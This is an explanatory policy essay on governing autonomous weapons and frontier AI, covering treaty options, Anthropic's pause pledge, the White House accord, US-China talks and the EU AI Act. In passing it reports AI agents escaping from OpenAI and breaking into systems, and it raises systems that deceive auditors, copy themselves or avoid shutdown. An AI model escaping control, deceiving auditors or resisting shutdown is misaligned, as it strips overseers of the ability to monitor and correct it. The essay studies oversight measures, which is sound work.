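Armies must already distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, so autonomous weapons are not in the legal vacuum that some people describe. But governments mostly review their own new weapons, often in secret, and courts act after people have died. Humanitarian law also concerns how armies fight, so it does little to restrict a weapon that meets every rule but makes war more likely.

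A complete ban on autonomous weapons would outlaw the automatic defenses that protect ships from missiles, and no major military would agree to that. Even Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaigners, asks only for a ban on weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and for restrictions on the rest.

The great powers will accept non-binding norms, though such norms are easy to dismiss. The 2019 principles and the Lima statement are both examples. Governments could add a hotline for incidents involving autonomous weapons, or agree to keep these weapons away from each other's nuclear forces. The usual mistake is to treat such a norm as finished. One sign of this is an announcement that includes no review date and no way to check compliance.

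On the merits, a partial ban like the one the Red Cross proposed is the best of the four. It targets the weapons most likely to be used for massacres and does not restrict defenses. It also does fairly well on the earlier checklist if it includes regular reviews. Even if AGI does not arrive until 2062, the median date in Walsh's old survey, governments would by then have decades of experience with the rules.

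Its weakness is that compliance is hard to verify. A drone that waits for a pilot's order and one that attacks by itself can be the same aircraft with different software, and a soldier could switch between them in minutes. Satellite images can show missile silos but not which software a drone is running. Countries could require each weapon to keep a tamper-proof record of who approved a strike and what that person knew, which inspectors could examine afterwards. No army has offered to open such records to a rival. Engineers could start building verification tools before any treaty exists, as Keepin did with his instruments for measuring nuclear material.

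Timing is the other difficulty. Aguirre advised starting with weapons that are easy to abuse and give the major powers little advantage. In 2020, small drones that hunt people seemed to fit that description. His critic predicted that agreement would get harder as the weapons proved useful in battle. After the war in Ukraine, few generals would call such drones unimportant. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and another two years of talks will probably make it worse.

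If the experts are deadlocked in 2028, supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write their own treaty. Some former military officials already recommend preparing for this. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in 1997, after talks under the same convention had produced only restrictions. More than 160 countries joined their treaty, and many destroyed their stocks. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five countries on or near Russia's border, including Finland and Poland, decided to withdraw.

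A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have similar results. It would discourage exports and make it harder for armed groups and small states to buy weapons that find and attack people, which would reduce the danger of massacres. It would do much less about the danger of war between great powers, because the countries most likely to fight one would not be members. A modest agreement accepted by the United States, Russia and China would do more to address that danger than a strict one without them, so supporters have good reason to keep working in Geneva even if they also start a treaty elsewhere.

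## Choosing rules for the most capable AI systems

Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most frontier AI. Rules for frontier AI have to address harms ranging from a hacked hospital to the permanent loss of human control. People want very different rules depending on how likely they think loss of control is.

### Restriction or resilience

People who think AI could end human control usually want to slow its development, license it or limit it by treaty. Under a licensing law, a company would need a government's permission to train a model above a certain size, much as a utility needs a permit to run a reactor. Under a treaty, governments could track the specialized chips that large training runs need, and forbid such runs until researchers knew how to make the resulting models safe. Supporters of a treaty accept that it would be expensive for industry and financial markets,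 but think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2026, combines several of these ideas. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

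Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm and quickly correct its cause. A government might pay hospitals to replace old software, require companies to report accidents, and protect employees who reveal dangers, so that no single defense has to work every time. It would also let many developers offer powerful models, including ones anyone can download, so that defenders have the same tools as attackers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they also make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, so they count research into how AI fails as protection.

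Narayanan and Kapoor object to restriction partly because it is hard to enforce. Many people know how to train AI models, and computing keeps getting cheaper, so a limit that affects five companies today might have to cover thousands of people in ten years. Restriction also keeps powerful AI in a few hands, which gives those few political and economic power and makes everyone else depend on the same models. If most hospitals used one licensed model, a single flaw could affect all of them on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

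The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein goes further. She sees no risk of superintelligence and thinks the danger is authoritarian people who control the software. Anyone who shares this fear will see a license that a hostile government can grant or refuse as part of the danger. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that the fear has some basis.

Supporters of restriction reply that resilience works only if people get a chance to learn, and nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release, or a pathogen made with its help. They can also point out that power over AI is already concentrated, even without a licensing law, because frontier models cost so much to train that only a handful of companies build them. Voters have even less influence over those companies than over a government agency.

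Both sides are right about the harms they have in mind. Resilience suits harms that come as many separate incidents, such as fraud and most cyberattacks, while restriction suits a harm that nobody can undo. The two approaches conflict most directly over whether developers may release their most capable models for anyone to download, because a government can't both allow this and keep such models under control. On many other questions, a government can combine the two.

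### Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies made the first rules for frontier AI. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause development of stronger models if its safety measures were not good enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

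A sensible argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and its rivals carry on, less careful companies will soon have the most capable systems. But a promise to pause only when ahead offers little protection in a close race, because a pause is then least likely and companies are most tempted to cut corners. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model likewise takes only as much care as its lead allows.

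The original pledge bound one company and lasted less than two and a half years. No outsider could enforce it. OpenAI's training pauses show that a company can stop without a standing promise, but OpenAI stopped after its agents had escaped. A pledge made in advance is useful because rivals and governments can plan around it, but they can't if the company may withdraw it when it becomes expensive.

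### Calls to slow down together

If no company can stop alone without falling too far behind, they could slow down together. In July, employees called in a letter for the industry to pace its development, and in September Dario Amodei took up the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and OpenAI's November agreement with four outside research groups partly fulfils his promise.

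Neither the letter nor the essay committed anyone to slowing down. Coordination is also harder to arrange than evaluation, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law unless a government allows it. Governments may be slow to help. In a June essay, Amodei compared politicians dealing with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

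On November 22 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, also warned that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people's actions over the next year will have great consequences (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. He also criticized colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think the only remaining task is to make it safe.

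Wang's main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on November 20 that he had found the proof with Claude. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* says that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. Wang reasons that AI research is less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so AI will soon automate it. This doesn't quite follow, because a computer can check a proof, but a researcher also has to choose a worthwhile question and judge messy results. AI agents were still failing at that kind of work in July.

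Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. Wang answered some of this criticism the next day. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted every company to use the "vast majority" of its computing power to serve customers instead of making AI improve itself.

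An auditor could at least measure the share in that proposal, but a share is the wrong thing to limit because the total can grow. Suppose a company uses half its computing power for self-improvement, then cuts the share to a tenth while its total computing power grows tenfold. It now uses twice as much for self-improvement. A useful commitment would set an absolute limit and a date, and name someone outside the company to check it.

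### The White House accord

The companies' most specific joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

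The one-page text describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it too. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

These promises address the failures of 2026 quite well. Before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor with access to OpenAI's tests could have noticed that the company hadn't turned on its monitors. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it should also apply to models that never reach the public.

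The accord is weak where it leaves decisions to the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and nothing in the four layers requires it to stop training if the results are bad. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding".

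The accord has since become more definite. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), and on December 3 it met the companies to set dates. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team and announce a process for their controls by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The accord is still nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

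Because the commitments have dates, people can check whether a company has kept them, which they couldn't do with a promise to be responsible. In February 2027 a reader could check which auditors the companies hired, whether those auditors may examine unreleased models, and whether outsiders can read their findings. If the public learns only that an audit took place, the accord will have produced little evidence about safety.

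The accord could also become the basis of a law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators would find it easier to require what the companies already do. But companies could also use the accord to argue that no law is needed, and its text supports either outcome.

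### The order on "super intelligence"

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also signed an executive order on "super intelligence". It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order places no duty on any developer, though it is easy to mistake for a safety rule. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints it in full.

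The order gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in existing American law, so it covers a program that recommends films as well as a system far more capable than the best humans. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new legal definition. Until Congress or the president adopts one, an American official who mentions "SI risks" may mean anything from a faulty chatbot to human extinction. A law such as the one Sanders proposes would also prohibit nearly all AI if it banned "superintelligence" and used the order's definition.

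### The talks between the United States and China

Neither the accord nor an American law can stop a Chinese company from building a dangerous system, and fear of China is one of the most common arguments against slowing down. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to start a dialogue that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

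Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of the dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and warning each other directly about serious incidents. The warnings may be the most valuable part. If AI agents that had escaped from an American company broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A call within the first hour could prevent retaliation, if the company had noticed the escape by then.

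The summit produced statements but no detailed agreement. Trump announced on November 20 that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) points out that nobody said what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent was more specific about military AI, though he gave two versions of what the leaders had agreed. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. Under the second wording, a single drone could still choose its own target. Without a published text, nobody can tell which version the two leaders meant.

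The two countries are still competing. On November 16, days before the summit, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the agreement on military AI was unrelated to this competition. Rivals negotiated arms treaties during the Cold War, so progress is possible despite the competition. But the dialogue currently depends on two leaders who get on well, and Trump has two years left in office.

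### A law with penalties

The European Union's AI Act contains rules that the American arrangements lack. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

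Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model and order a company to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, whereas a company that breaks the White House accord risks only some embarrassment.

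The law still has large gaps. It does not cover military use, or research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so these duties would probably not have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The voluntary accord covers more than the binding law on this point. A company that dislikes the European rules can also keep a model out of Europe and continue developing it elsewhere.

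| Decision | What it requires | Who has to comply | How long it lasts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original pause pledge | A pause if safety measures are inadequate | Anthropic | Until February 2026 | None |
| The July letter and Amodei's essay | Nothing, except the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised | Those two companies | As long as they choose | None |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | Six companies | As long as they choose | None |
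| US-China dialogue | Talks and an incident channel | Two governments | As long as both want it | None |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports | Developers that offer models in Europe | Until the EU changes the law | Fines and removal from the market |

The European rules do best on the earlier checklist, because they outlast any one chief executive and the Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold as technology changes. However, the powers to enforce them are only a few months old, and if officials are afraid to use those powers, the rules would protect people no better than a pledge.

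### Choosing when people disagree about the risk

A government can't wait for skeptics and worried experts to agree, because months of structured debate hardly moved them. But it may not have to know who is right. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe this century by a tenth, and that such a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, the expected saving is

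0.0038 × 0.1 × 8 billion ≈ 3 million lives

With the 20 percent given by the worried group in the later study, it is

0.20 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 160 million lives

These figures are rough, and the 0.38 percent covers only extinction, while the 20 percent includes catastrophes that people would survive. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 50, but even the lower one makes the measure look worthwhile. If the measure cost $15 billion, it would save lives at about $5,000 each on the lower estimate, close to what charity evaluators calculate for the best malaria programs, and at less than $100 each on the higher one.

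The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the measure cuts the risk by a tenth, because nobody has shown that any rule for AI does. If the measure cut the risk by only a thousandth, it would save about 30,000 lives on the skeptical estimate, at roughly $500,000 each. Rich countries often spend more than that to prevent a death on the roads. The calculation therefore justifies paying for measures that are fairly cheap and probably helpful, even for people who think the danger is small, but it doesn't show that a particular measure helps.

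The argument fails if the measure creates a danger of similar size. Imagine that a strict licensing system cuts the risk from AI by a tenth but, by concentrating power, adds a 0.1 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship. Someone who starts from 20 percent gains two percentage points of safety and loses a tenth of a point, so the license is clearly worth having. Someone who starts from 0.38 percent gains 0.038 points and loses 0.1, so the license makes the world more dangerous. The two effects cancel when the original risk is 1 percent:

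break-even risk = added danger / share of the risk removed = 0.1% / 0.1 = 1%

The 0.1 percent figure is invented, but the example explains why Narayanan and Kapoor can oppose licensing without being careless about catastrophe. The size of the risk decides whether a measure like this one is justified, and no calculation can satisfy both sides.

The argument also fails if it rests entirely on tiny probabilities. If Bostrom's 10^16 possible future lives count in full, a one in a billion chance of saving them is worth 10 million lives in expectation, which would justify almost any law. But an opponent can claim with equal confidence that the same law has a one in a billion chance of preventing the invention that would have saved humanity. Nobody has evidence for either probability, so the calculation can't show whether the law does more good than harm.

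One sign of this mistake is that the argument would support the opposite policy equally well. Another is that its conclusion stays the same however low the probability falls. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all numerical estimates of existential risk because they see no sound basis for them. That rule is too strict for the comparison between 0.38 and 20 percent, which uses the numbers only to show that the choice doesn't depend on them, but it is a good rule when an argument rests on one chance in a billion.

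### Measures for both views

The table sorts the main proposals by whether they make sense on each view. The entries are judgments, and "early arrival" means AGI within about five years.

| Measure | If AI could end human control | If AI is a normal technology | Does it depend on early arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits that include unreleased models | Worth having, though a deceptive system might pass | Worth having, because auditors also find ordinary faults | No |
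| Incident reports and protection for employees who reveal dangers | Gives warnings while failures are still small | Lets the industry learn as airlines do | No |
| Stronger defenses against cyberattacks and epidemics | Helps, but not enough alone | The main protection | No |
| A US-China incident channel | Helps prevent a panic and prepares for a treaty | Helps prevent a crisis | No |
| Tools to verify what data centers are doing | Any treaty needs them | Some use in enforcing ordinary rules | No, but they take years to build |
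| Licenses for the largest training runs | Worth having if governments can enforce them | Costly, and concentrates power | Partly, because enforcement gets harder as computing gets cheaper |
| An immediate pause or a ban on superintelligence | Strong protection if rivals join | Gives up benefits for little safety | The pause does, but the ban doesn't |
| Free release of the most capable models | Dangerous, because nobody can take them back | Good for competition and defense | Riskier if arrival is early |

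The first five make sense on both views, and some already have support from people who expect very different futures. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the AI Futures Project about transparency and audits. Das (2025) reports in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that in November 2025 OpenAI recommended shared safety standards, public oversight that grows with a system's capabilities, and work on resilience. OpenAI also said that evidence about safety should inform decisions about slowing development. A company gives up little by supporting a rule that doesn't exist yet, but legislators can cite that support.

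These measures would not be enough if the worried group is right and AGI arrives in 2028, because audits can find a dangerous system without stopping its developer from using it. A person who puts the risk at 20 percent has good reason to support a pause as well. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, wants a temporary global pause. He argues that China is worried about existential risk too, and that it is a mistake to give up on a deal before trying. A skeptic will still think a pause sacrifices too much.

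A government that isn't sure whether AI is an existential risk could prepare for a pause by passing a law that lets a regulator stop a training run if outside evaluators find specific evidence, for example that a system can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. If skeptics are correct, the law would have little effect on them, because evaluators would never find that evidence. Skeptics would still be right to worry that officials might abuse the power, so the law should let companies appeal to a court and should expire after a few years unless legislators renew it.
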